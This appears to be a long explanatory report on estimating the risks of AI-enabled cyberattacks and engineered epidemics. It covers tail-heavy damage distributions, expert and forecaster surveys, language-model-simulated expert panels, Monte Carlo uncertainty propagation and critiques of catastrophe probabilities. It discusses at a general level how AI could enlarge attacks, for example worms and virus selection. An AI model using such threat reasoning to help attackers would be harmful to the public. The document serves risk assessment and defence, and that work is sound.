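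The estimate for a worm today uses an upper bound of $150 billion. The lower bound is $10 billion in the chapter on damage, but $1 billion in the calculation that uses the survey answers. The middle of the range on a logarithmic scale is $39 billion with the first lower bound and $12 billion with the second, so the choice changes the typical damage about threefold. The historical average is no more certain. Two worms that cost $1 billion and $10 billion average $5.5 billion, but a third that cost $100 billion would raise the average to $37 billion.

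### Three ways AI could increase harm

AI could lead to more attacks of the usual size, make every attack larger, or make extreme attacks more common relative to ordinary ones. The table compares these three cases using invented numbers, with expected harm doubling in each.

| | Attacks a year | Median loss | $a$ | Expected harm per year | Chance of an attack above $1 billion in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
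| Before AI | 20 | $1 million | 1.5 | $38 million | 0.03% |
| More attacks | 40 | $1 million | 1.5 | $76 million | 0.06% |
| Larger attacks | 20 | $2 million | 1.5 | $76 million | 0.09% |
| Longer tail | 20 | $1 million | 1.17 | $76 million | 0.3% |

A longer tail makes a billion-dollar attack ten times as likely as before AI, while doubling the number of attacks only doubles the likelihood. An estimate based only on how often attackers succeed would miss both kinds of increase in severity.

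Power laws in terrorism may come from a contest between attackers and the state. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) describes Clauset, Young and Gleditsch's explanation, in which larger plots are exponentially less likely to succeed. In a simplified version, suppose terrorists plan attacks with every length of preparation equally often. Each extra month doubles the number of people an attack could kill but cuts the chance that it goes ahead by 62%. This produces a power law with an exponent of 1.38. If AI let attackers triple the number of potential victims each month instead, with the same risk of failure, the exponent would fall to 0.87 and the average death toll would be infinite. The same could happen if AI helped large plots avoid detection. This is a toy calculation, but it shows how a modest change in planning could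 greatly lengthen the tail.

Some of these changes would show up in records of attacks much sooner than others. In the example, a doubling in the number of attacks or in the median loss would probably be clear within a year. A change in the tail would take longer to detect, because the standard error of a fitted exponent is about $a/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of attacks that follow the power law. With 20 attacks, the error is about 0.34, as large as the difference between 1.5 and 1.17. Halving the error takes about 80 attacks, or four years of data. If only 6% of attacks follow the power law, as with the deadly attacks that Clauset's team studied, collecting that many would take more than 60 years.

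Developers therefore need evidence about severity before attacks happen. Testers could measure whether a model helps people reach more victims, as well as whether it helps them succeed at all. For worms, Halstead and Righetti write that AI could increase the damage in three ways, by reducing mistakes such as WannaCry's kill switch, by helping people who want to cause broad destruction, and by finding flaws that have no patch. A test in which people improve a harmless worm inside a closed network could measure how much AI reduces mistakes. For epidemics, an uplift study that only counts how many people make a virus would not detect a model's help in choosing a deadlier one, which could raise $D$.

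### How the response limits the damage

The harm from an attack also depends on how quickly people respond. In Halstead and Righetti's simple model of WannaCry, triggering the kill switch two hours later raises the number of infections from 230,000 to 737,000, and six hours later to about 8 million. Attackers can try to leave defenders less time to respond by using a worm that spreads quietly and damages files only after it has reached many computers, though such a worm is harder to write.

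AI can also help defenders find flaws and write patches, but some steps, such as getting users to install the patches, are hard to speed up. Halstead and Righetti think that users of popular software now install 90% of patches within two weeks to three months. They expect better AI hacking tools to increase the risk during that period. The longer-term effect is less clear, because software companies can use the same tools to remove flaws before releasing a product.

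For epidemics, the response includes quarantine and vaccines. Some experts Righetti interviewed pointed out that governments have stopped Ebola outbreaks from spreading worldwide, while others said COVID-19 showed how hard containment can be. Smallpox is a special case because a vaccine exists and many countries keep stocks of it.

The harm from each attack also depends on how many attacks happen at once, because response capacity is limited, although the basic formula treats the two as separate. Suppose repair teams can restore 10 companies a week, and each company loses $1 million for every week it is offline. If hackers hit 10 companies at once, the total loss is $10 million. If they hit 20, half are offline for one week and half for two, so the total is $30 million. Doubling the number of attacks then triples the harm, even if AI hasn't made the attacks more sophisticated.

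## Estimates from experts and forecasters

Some of the numbers a risk model needs can't be found in a database or measured by experiment. For example, nobody has measured how many more people would try to start an epidemic if success became easier. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, point out that researchers can't run controlled experiments on real attackers. They also distinguish these quantities from ordinary forecasts, such as election forecasts, which can be scored once the result is known. An estimate of an attacker's chance of success usually can't be scored, because a single break-in is compatible with a chance of 5% or of 50%. Modellers therefore ask people who know the subject, and the answers depend a lot on how they ask.

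The standard method is Delphi, which RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts answer alone and give their reasons, a facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds. According to Lorenz and Fritz, three rounds typically take three to four months, and each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. For a 1990 risk assessment of five US nuclear plants, several hundred experts spent years estimating hundreds of parameters.

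### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI used a modified version of Delphi called IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. In its study of ransomware against small companies, it worked like this:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage for how confident they are that the truth lies between the two extremes.
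2. **Discuss.** The experts meet online and go through their differences, with superforecasters leading the discussion.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert gives a second set of numbers in private.
4. **Aggregate.** The team combines the final answers.

People asked for a 90% interval tend to give one that is too narrow. Under IDEA, they choose a range first and then say how sure they are of it, which Murray and colleagues say reduces overconfidence. An analyst can then stretch all the ranges to the same confidence level. For example, if an expert gives a best guess of 40% and a range of 30–60% with 60% confidence, stretching the range to 90% confidence multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 1.5, giving 25–70%.

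Collecting expert estimates takes a lot of work, even for one risk model. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. With ten factors and five benchmark tasks, each expert had to give 50 sets of four numbers in each of two rounds, or 400 numbers in total. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline for one factor and gave an estimate three times lower. Another gave the same answer for every task, regardless of difficulty.

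Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's average, as one would expect if they knew that their peers disagreed. The correlation was 0.38 on average, but it varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. Two experts who give equally wide ranges can therefore have very different amounts of doubt.

The method of combining experts' answers can matter as much as the answers. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.3%, but the average is 2.3%, mostly because of the 10% estimate. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the average is the correct probability. The median is safer if the 10% might be a careless answer.

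### Weighting experts by test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, described a way in 1991 to give better judges more weight. The analyst adds test questions whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. For each question, the experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If they judge their own uncertainty well, the truth should fall below the 5th percentile 5% of the time, between the 5th and the 50th 45% of the time, and so on. Each expert's weight is then

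$$w \propto C \times I$$

where $C$ is the calibration score, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, and $I$ is the information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert whose calibration falls below a chosen minimum gets no weight.

Suppose two experts answer ten test questions. The truth falls below Anna's range once and above it once. In the other eight questions, it falls below her median four times and above it four times. Ben gives narrower ranges, with twice Anna's information score, but the truth falls below his range twice and above it three times. Anna's calibration score is about 0.83 and Ben's is about 0.014, so Anna gets 97% of the weight. If the minimum calibration score were 0.05, Ben would get no weight.

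The method needs test questions that resemble the real ones, and these are hard to find for AI risk. Someone who can accurately estimate the death tolls of past influenza pandemics may know little about terrorists' intentions.

### A survey on AI and epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better forecasts, ran the largest survey of expert opinion on AI and biological weapons. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025), it asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters, or superforecasters, for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how that probability would change if AI achieved certain evaluation results in early 2026.

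One of those results was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. The median expert put the yearly risk of such an epidemic at 0.3% in general and 1.5% if AI achieved this result. Since each such epidemic kills more than 100,000 people, the increase of 1.2 percentage points implies at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

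In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert's risk estimate is 1.25% if AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With two safeguards in place, the estimate falls to 0.4%, which removes about nine-tenths of the added risk. The first safeguard requires the most advanced models to have closed weights and protection against jailbreaks. The second legally requires companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar materials to screen customers and orders.

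The group was badly wrong about timing. Participants answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to an article carried by Wish Pittsburgh, and most thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. By April 2025, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched them. The institute thinks AI had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

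The risk is not necessarily 1.5% now, because a conditional forecast also reflects whatever else would probably be true if the condition held. For example, a forecaster may think AI will match virologists by 2026 only if it is advancing very fast. Their 1.5% estimate then reflects both the test result and the other dangerous abilities they would expect AI to have by 2028. Any one person who holds both the 0.3% and 1.5% estimates must also give the condition a probability of at most 20%, because a higher probability would push the overall risk above 0.3%.

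### Forecasts checked against a laboratory trial

A later survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues), asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete the three core tasks in Hong's laboratory trial. It collected the forecasts before the trial's results were in, so they could be checked against the outcome.

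| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, perhaps because people who have done laboratory work for years forget how hard it is for beginners. The groups were small, though, and the differences between them weren't statistically significant. The forecasters mainly got the absolute success rates wrong. Their medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is just inside the trial's 95% interval for that ratio.

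Across the two surveys, experts underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology test, and then overestimated how much AI would help people in a laboratory. A modeller who asks experts to convert a test score into uplift needs the second kind of estimate to be accurate.

The trial survey's panel also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, although AI had already met the virology condition that had raised the earlier panel's estimate to 1.5%. The new panel had different members, some of whom may not have known about the result, and answered a slightly different question. Still, many forecasters seem to have given the test less weight once AI had passed it.

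Of the 77 respondents, 65 returned after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six of them lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

These results also provide something like Cooke's test questions. The 15 people who had forecast the trial best, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, gave a median estimate of outbreak risk of 0.18% before the results and 0.10% after them. Weighting by performance would therefore lower the estimate somewhat, but it would not settle much, because the middle half of these 15 people's initial estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%. People can agree about how novices will do in a laboratory and still disagree greatly about how likely an attack or accident is.

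### Two panels, thirty times apart

Two other surveys give seemingly contradictory estimates for AI catastrophes by 2030. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts, the estimated probability of catastrophic outcomes is at least 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3%.

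| | MIT | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a catastrophe | For example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms | An event similar to one that kills at least 10% of the world's population, with AI as the direct cause |
| Who answered | Company risk specialists, staff of AI safety institutes, professors and policymakers | Members of the institute's AI panel |
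| Question | Divide the probability among five levels of harm, for each of 24 risks | Probability of one event by a given date |
| Assumption about safeguards | Nobody adds new measures against AI risks | None stated |
| Figure reported | Average | Usually the median in the institute's surveys |

The definitions could explain the whole gap, so both panels could be right. Ten per cent of the world's population is about 820 million people, so the institute's threshold for deaths is 820 times as high as MIT's. If deaths from AI catastrophes followed a power law with the exponent of 0.62 that Cirillo and Taleb estimated for epidemics, events that reach the institute's threshold would be about 64 times as rare as events that reach MIT's. A 10% chance of at least 1 million deaths would then correspond to a 0.16% chance of at least 820 million. Nobody knows the right exponent for AI.

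MIT's definition also includes losses that would look nothing like an extinction scenario. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, as in the estimate that Anterola and colleagues use, it will cost $2.5 trillion over five years. AI would do $100 billion of damage by adding 4% to that. The definition seems to allow adding up losses in this way, though the MIT experts may not have done so.

The form of the question probably raised MIT's numbers too. People who divide 100% among five boxes tend to put something in each, and someone with no idea might put 20% in the top one. Even when MIT asked the experts to assume reasonable, cost-effective safeguards, the average for all 24 risks stayed above 5%. Very high estimates also raise an average more than a median.

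The MIT figures are also hard to interpret together. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they all came from the same event, the chance would be 10%. MIT says most established risk management frameworks would call a 10% chance over five years intolerable. Whether that judgement applies here depends on whether the catastrophe is $100 billion in fraud losses or a million deaths.

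### Language models as estimators

To simulate experts for its cyber risk models, SaferAI gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the descriptions of five fictional cybersecurity specialists and asked it to answer as each of them. On the one risk model that human experts also estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied together. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage are each 50% lower, the expected harm is 87.5% lower.

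The simulated experts also disagreed less than the humans did, perhaps because all five were the same model. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower estimate for an AI that could solve a harder task, although they were told it could also solve all the easier ones. The human estimates of total risk rose steadily with task difficulty.

Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark, showed the panel the other agents' scores, and asked it to estimate the missing one. Two leading models were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other scores. Most of the improvement came from knowing which AI systems the agents used, and when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the estimates were little better than noise. The models seem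 to know which AI systems are strong, but that is not evidence that they know how criminals behave. The ranges the panelists gave contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

One clear advantage of simulated panels is that researchers can quickly rerun them. In a ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found a consistent gap between the simulated and human panels. They read the models' reasoning, traced the gap to an ambiguous question, clarified the question and got estimates consistent with the human ones. Reconvening a human panel for this would take weeks.

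In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of catastrophe forecasts by language models. It uses the median forecast of four models, which at launch were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The table shows the models' probabilities for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the population, next to human experts' answers to a similar question.

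| By the end of | AIRO | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

AIRO's median forecast for the next 12 months is 0.01%. The remaining years to the end of 2030 must therefore average about 0.14% a year, which is a steep rise. The forecast risk also rises with AI capabilities. Each model forecast what the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, would be in six months. When the model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high.

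The institute argues that these numbers can be trusted because an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026. But the benchmark can only score forecasts on resolved questions, and no AI catastrophe has happened. The four models also come from two companies and probably learned from much of the same text, which may include experts' published estimates. Their agreement with each other or with the experts is therefore weak evidence. Even so, their forecasts for 2050 range from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. AIRO seems more useful for tracking changes than for establishing the level of risk, though replacing one of the models may also change AIRO's estimate.

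### Asking for the final risk or for its parts

The institute asks survey respondents to estimate the final risk directly, while SaferAI and Righetti calculate it from its parts. Supporters of the second method argue that data exist for some of the parts, such as the number of people with biology PhDs, and that readers can see where experts disagree. Critics reply that multiplying many parts together can leave out routes to harm, and that small errors accumulate.

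How much they accumulate depends on whether they cancel. If each of $n$ factors is typically wrong by a multiple of $k$, in random directions, the product is typically wrong by about

$$k^{\sqrt{n}}$$

If an estimate multiplies six factors, each wrong by a factor of 2, the result is typically wrong by a factor of about 5.5 when the errors are unrelated, and by a factor of 64 when they all go in the same direction. Breaking an estimate into parts therefore helps when the errors in the parts are unrelated and a direct guess would be wrong by a factor of ten or more. It can do worse than a direct guess if, for example, the modeller is pessimistic about every factor.

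Righetti combined the two approaches. Six subject specialists and five superforecasters spent about five hours each on the bioterrorism model in March and April 2025. They read a draft of the report, gave a range for every factor, saw the product of their estimates, and gave a final estimate that could differ from it. They could revise their answers after reading a summary of the others' answers.

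The reviewers' median estimate of the chance of an epidemic was 0.1% a year in the baseline and 0.6% in the AI scenario, compared with Righetti's 0.15% and 1.05%. Several reviewers gave final estimates that differed from the product of their own factors, but for the group as a whole the two were close. Estimating each factor separately also showed which were most uncertain. The median 90% range spanned about a factor of 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for the number of deaths.

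The agreement with Righetti is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers had read the draft's numbers before giving their own. Righetti acknowledges that showing people the numbers informs them but can also anchor them. The reviewers also disagreed more than the similar medians suggest, since some of their ranges for the same factor did not overlap.

The trial survey offers a more independent check. When forecasters imagined a new trial in which AI raised novices' success from 5% to 25%, their median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, a factor of 2.3. In Righetti's model, multiplying only the science graduates' laboratory success by five multiplies the risk by 1.9. For a tenfold gain, the factors are 4.3 in the survey and 3.1 in the model. The survey's outbreak question covers accidents as well as attacks, so its risk levels aren't comparable with the model's, but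 the two methods roughly agree on how much laboratory help matters. Such methods don't always agree. In the survey on computer worms, direct answers about damage were far higher than the past record could support.

A modeller can learn most by asking experts for a direct estimate first, then for estimates of the parts, and then for an explanation of any difference. This order also prevents the product of the parts from influencing the direct estimate.

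### Numbers without a validated method

Some critics object to using such probabilities in policy at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification". They argue that people tend to trust numbers because most numbers people see, such as car insurers' estimates of accident risk, come from a tested method. They wrote the essay in 2024 and reposted it in October 2026, saying that the newer estimates are no more rigorous.

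Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. An inductive estimate uses past cases, but they think no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough. A deductive estimate uses a reliable theory, as astronomers do when they combine physics with past records to estimate the risk of asteroid impacts, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is subjective judgement, but they argue that a government can't justify burdensome restrictions, such as limits on open-weight models, with a number that nobody can explain.

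Good forecasters can point to their record on other questions, but that record shows little about their skill with rare events. Forecasting tournaments often score people by the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 per question. When the true chance is 0.1%, a forecast of 1% scores on average only 0.00008 points worse than a forecast of 0.1%, so even this tenfold error barely affects a forecaster's score.

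Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. They limit their claim to extinction and similar outcomes, so their objection applies fully to the 2100 column of a dashboard such as AIRO, but much less to estimates of ransomware risk, because modellers can count attacks. Engineered epidemics fall in between, because there is no past case, but there are data on some of the factors and a trial can test others.

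Righetti responds to this kind of doubt by arguing that governments have to decide anyway, and that a model at least shows which assumptions a decision rests on. SaferAI similarly argues for publishing exact numbers because experts can then identify where they disagree. Neither argument shows that the numbers are accurate, but some decisions don't need accurate numbers. Using Righetti's figures, an epidemic with 2.5 million deaths would cost about $23 trillion, so a safeguard that costs $1 billion a year is worth having if it lowers the yearly chance of such an epidemic by more than 0.004 percentage points. The reviewers' medians put the added risk from AI at 0.5 points, over 100 times as much. A restriction that costs $100 billion a year would have to lower the chance by 0.43 points, which is nearly all of the added risk the reviewers estimated. An error of a factor of two could reverse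 that decision, so Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for a tested method is hard to answer in such cases.

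## Carrying uncertainty through the model and checking the result

Experts and records give a range for each factor in a risk model, and the modeller has to combine these into a range for the yearly harm. Multiplying all the low ends together, and then all the high ends, gives an interval that is far too wide unless every estimate errs in the same direction. Monte Carlo simulation avoids this by drawing a random value from each range and multiplying the values, thousands of times.

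Here is the invented ransomware example again, with two steps in the attack instead of four:

200 gangs × 5 attempts each × 10% get in × 20% then lock the files × $3 million = $60 million a year

Suppose each of the five factors is uncertain by a factor of 3 either way. The 90% interval for the number of gangs, for example, runs from 67 to 600.

### From ranges to a spread of results

The modeller first fits a curve to each range. A probability needs a curve that stays between 0% and 100%, such as the Beta distribution, whose two parameters work roughly like counts of past successes and failures. With 2 and 8, it has an average of 20% and a 90% interval from 4% to 43%. Counts and damages can't be negative but often have no clear maximum, so a lognormal curve suits them. For a 90% interval from $L$ to $U$, its standard deviation on the logarithmic scale is

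$$\sigma = \frac{\ln(U/L)}{3.29}$$

because a 90% interval on a bell curve is 3.29 standard deviations wide. For the gangs, $\sigma$ is 0.67. SaferAI instead uses the PERT distribution for quantities, a relative of the Beta with a fixed minimum and maximum. Murray and colleagues chose it to keep the method simple. A maximum prevents absurd values, but it also means that the simulation can never produce a loss above it.

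The computer then draws a value from each curve. Three draws might look like this:

| Gangs | Attempts each | Get in | Lock the files | Loss per success | Harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 310 | 3 | 14% | 9% | $5 million | $59 million |
| 150 | 9 | 25% | 30% | $2.4 million | $243 million |
| 90 | 4 | 6% | 22% | $1.5 million | $7 million |

After 10,000 draws, the computer sorts the results. The middle one is the median, and cutting off the lowest 500 and the highest 500 leaves the 90% interval. More draws would make these figures more precise but wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about the number of gangs.

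### When factors move together

If the factors are independent, high draws for some tend to offset low draws for others. By the square-root rule for combining errors, the harm is uncertain by a factor of $3^{\sqrt{5}}$, or about 12, either way. If all five rise and fall together, nothing cancels, and the harm is uncertain by a factor of $3^5$, or 243, either way. The table also shows two cases in between, where every pair of factors has the same correlation on the logarithmic scale. Every row uses lognormal curves for all five factors and has a median of $60 million.

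| Correlation | Uncertain either way by | 90% interval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | $5 million to $700 million | $183 million |
| 0.2 | 27 | $2 million to $1.6 billion | $450 million |
| 0.5 | 70 | $0.9 million to $4.2 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 1 | 243 | $0.2 million to $15 billion | $16 billion |

(The averages in the lower rows are too high, because a lognormal curve sometimes puts a probability above 100%. Capping the probabilities in the last row cuts its average to about $8.5 billion.)

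Even a weak correlation can change a decision. Suppose a regulator allows at most a 5% chance that the yearly harm exceeds $1 billion. If the factors are independent, the chance is 3% and the AI model passes, but a correlation of 0.2 between them raises the chance to 8% and the model fails.

Most risk models assume their factors are independent, although Jackson and colleagues say this is rarely justified. A model with $n$ factors has $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise correlations, so going from 5 factors to 10 raises the number from 10 to 45. Modellers have too little data to estimate so many, and adding more uncertain numbers to the model might do more harm than good.

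SaferAI's simulation accounts for one source of correlation between factors, which is that each expert's outlook affects all of their answers. In each draw, it takes every factor from one expert's answers. Suppose one expert puts each of four factors at twice the central estimate and another puts each at half. Multiplying four factors from the same expert gives either 16 times the overall central estimate or a sixteenth of it, which is about 8 times on average. Picking an expert separately for each factor would give an average of about 2.4 times.

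Modellers can also use a copula, which correlates the draws for different factors without changing each factor's own distribution. Murray and colleagues left copulas out for simplicity. An easier option is to use a single correlation for all pairs of factors, as in the table, and report how much the result changes. Some correlations are negative, which narrows the range. For example, large companies may lose more in a successful attack but also be harder to break into.

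### The number to use

In the independent case, the average is about three times the median. The harm is below the average in 77% of the draws, and the top 5% of draws contribute 44% of the average.

A decision that weighs the cost of a safeguard against the harm it prevents should use the average harm. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and halves the harm. It saves about $92 million a year on average, so it is worth buying, but an estimate based on the median would put the savings at only $30 million. Someone who relied on the median in many such decisions would save money in most of them but lose far more in the rest. The median better describes what is typical, and the upper end of the interval matters to a regulator with a limit or a company that could go bankrupt. Since the average depends so much on the highest draws, a careful report gives all three.

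### Ignorance, chance and missing routes

The interval from 67 to 600 gangs reflects ignorance, and better intelligence could narrow it. Even if the modeller knew every factor exactly, the yearly number of successful attacks would still vary by chance. With an average of 20, it would usually be between 13 and 28. For ransomware, ignorance matters much more than chance. Chance matters more for Righetti's epidemic, because even if the yearly probability were known to be exactly 0.17%, almost every year would have no deaths and a very rare year would have millions.

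SaferAI's simulation includes uncertainty about the values of the model's factors, but not random variation in harm from year to year. A 10% chance of more than $1 billion in its results is therefore a 10% chance that the average yearly harm is that high, rather than a 10% chance of losing that much next year. A modeller can include both with a two-level simulation, in which an outer loop draws values for the factors and an inner loop uses them to simulate many possible years. Murray and colleagues did not do this, and they say their method probably underestimates the total where losses have heavy tails.

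Separating ignorance from chance also matters when new evidence arrives. Suppose one analyst is sure that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% every year, and another thinks it is equally likely to be 20% or zero. Both put next year's risk at 10%. After five years without a catastrophe, the first analyst's estimate is still 10%, while the second's should fall to about 5%.

Neither kind of simulation accounts for uncertainty about the model's structure. For example, Halstead and Righetti's worm model treats all lone professionals as equally able. Dropping that assumption would greatly raise the risk after Elite Exploit Uplift, but putting ranges on the model's numbers would not reveal this. Missing scenarios are a similar problem. *Dark Speculation* calls the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem", and proposes countering it by systematically generating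 and refining catastrophic scenarios.

Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different structures. Weather forecasters combine such models by giving more weight to those with a better track record, but AI risk models hardly have one. They can still be useful if they rank safeguards in the same order. For example, one model might put the yearly damage at $50 million and another at $2 billion, but both might show that screening customers prevents more of it than banning accounts. This agreement is weaker evidence if the inputs to both models came from the same experts.

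### Which factor matters most

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one factor at a time and keeps the others at their central values. The table does this for Righetti's AI scenario, in which the factors multiply to about 34,000 deaths a year. The ranges for deaths and intent are Righetti's, assuming that the tenfold margin around baseline intent also applies with AI. The range for getting past other obstacles covers the three values in Righetti's report. The range for laboratory success runs from the value without AI help to the imagined trial result.

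| Factor changed | Range | Deaths per year | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in an epidemic | 100,000 to 10 million | 1,400 to 138,000 | 100 |
| Graduates' intent, per million | 0.006 to 0.6 | 15,000 to 230,000 | 16 |
| PhDs' intent, per million | 0.03 to 3 | 29,000 to 89,000 | 3 |
| Graduates' laboratory success | 1% to 11% | 15,000 to 34,000 | 2.4 |
| Others and graduates getting past other obstacles | 26% to 50% | 28,000 to 49,000 | 1.7 |

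The number of deaths in an epidemic matters most. The table leaves out the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, but Righetti's reviewers were also less sure about deaths than about that chance.

Changing one factor at a time can miss what happens when several are high at once. Variance-based methods let all the factors vary together and calculate how much of the spread each one explains:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

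Here $Y$ is the result and $E[Y \mid X_i]$ is its average when factor $X_i$ has a given value. For a product of independent lognormal factors, measured on the logarithmic scale, each factor's share of the variance is $\sigma_i^2$ divided by the sum of all the $\sigma^2$. Righetti's 90% interval for yearly deaths in the AI scenario, from about 1,200 to 305,000, implies a $\sigma$ of 1.68, and the interval for deaths in an epidemic implies 1.40. Deaths in an epidemic therefore account for about 1.40² ÷ 1.68², or 70%, of the variance. This is approximate because the curves may not be exactly lognormal.

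If a developer wants to know how many times AI multiplies the risk, though, the number of deaths cancels out because it is the same with and without AI. The multiplier is 7.9 with the imagined trial result and 3.4 if AI gives graduates no help in the laboratory. An uplift study therefore helps estimate the multiplier but does little to narrow the range for total deaths.

For ransomware attacks on small companies, Murray and colleagues found that human experts disagreed more about AI's effect when the benchmark task was harder. The experts also disagreed much more about its effect on quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about its effect on probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. Better data on how many attackers there are might therefore narrow the estimate more than another test of hacking skill.

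### What more information is worth

A study is worth paying for only if its result could change a decision. In the ransomware example with independent factors, the $50 million safeguard is worth buying on average, but there is a 63% chance that the true harm is below $100 million, in which case the safeguard costs more than it saves. Learning the true harm first would let the developer avoid that mistake, which is worth about $20 million a year averaged over all the draws. Learning only the number of gangs is worth about $4 million, because the other four factors would still be uncertain.

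If the safeguard cost $5 million a year instead, it would almost always be worth buying, and even perfect knowledge of the harm would be worth only about $250,000, although the uncertainty is the same in both cases. More research on the harm would waste money here, though modellers often recommend studying whatever they know least about.

### Checking against events

Back-testing means running a model with the inputs of a past year and comparing the result with what happened. Insurers can check flood models this way, but nobody can back-test a model of AI catastrophes, because no such catastrophe has happened. Jackson and colleagues point out that back-testing is hard even for cyberattacks, because estimates of the damage differ so much between sources.

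Wide intervals make a model hard to refute. If the 90% interval for harm is $5 million to $700 million, recorded losses of $20 million and $400 million both fall inside it. Several models together give a better test. If SaferAI's nine cyber models had accurate 90% intervals and their errors were independent, there would be only about a 5% chance that six or fewer intervals contained the true figure. But someone would have to measure the true figure for all nine, and the errors might not be independent, since a shared mistake about AI could make many of the intervals miss.

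Even a prediction that is clearly wrong can have several explanations. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in losses and they stay flat, AI may have helped criminals less than expected, criminals may have been slow to adopt it, or defenders may have improved. SaferAI's cyber models assume that defenders don't react, so losses might stay flat only because defenders did react.

Researchers can test parts of a model sooner. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing randomised trial results with the model's estimates before adding those results to the model, because a result already used to set a factor can't also be used to check it. They also suggest checking whether the ranking of the most important factors stays the same when different experts supply the inputs. A stable ranking shows that the model is consistent, though it could still be wrong.

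Jackson and colleagues also recommend recording the evidence for each assumption and the confidence in it, so that someone notices when it stops being true. They think risk models should be updated after events such as the release of a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack, or the failure of a core assumption, and not only on a schedule. Anthropic's preview of Mythos would have triggered an update of the worm model, whereas a yearly review might have left its outdated forecast dates in use for months.

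### Nine predictions that events could refute

Most risk estimates are probabilities, which a single event rarely refutes. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, Harvard's Belfer Center, 2026) instead makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack that uses AI may happen. In an interview for Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Casper defines a major attack by the thresholds in California's SB 53 (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage). Fixing these thresholds in advance prevents later arguments about whether an attack was major.

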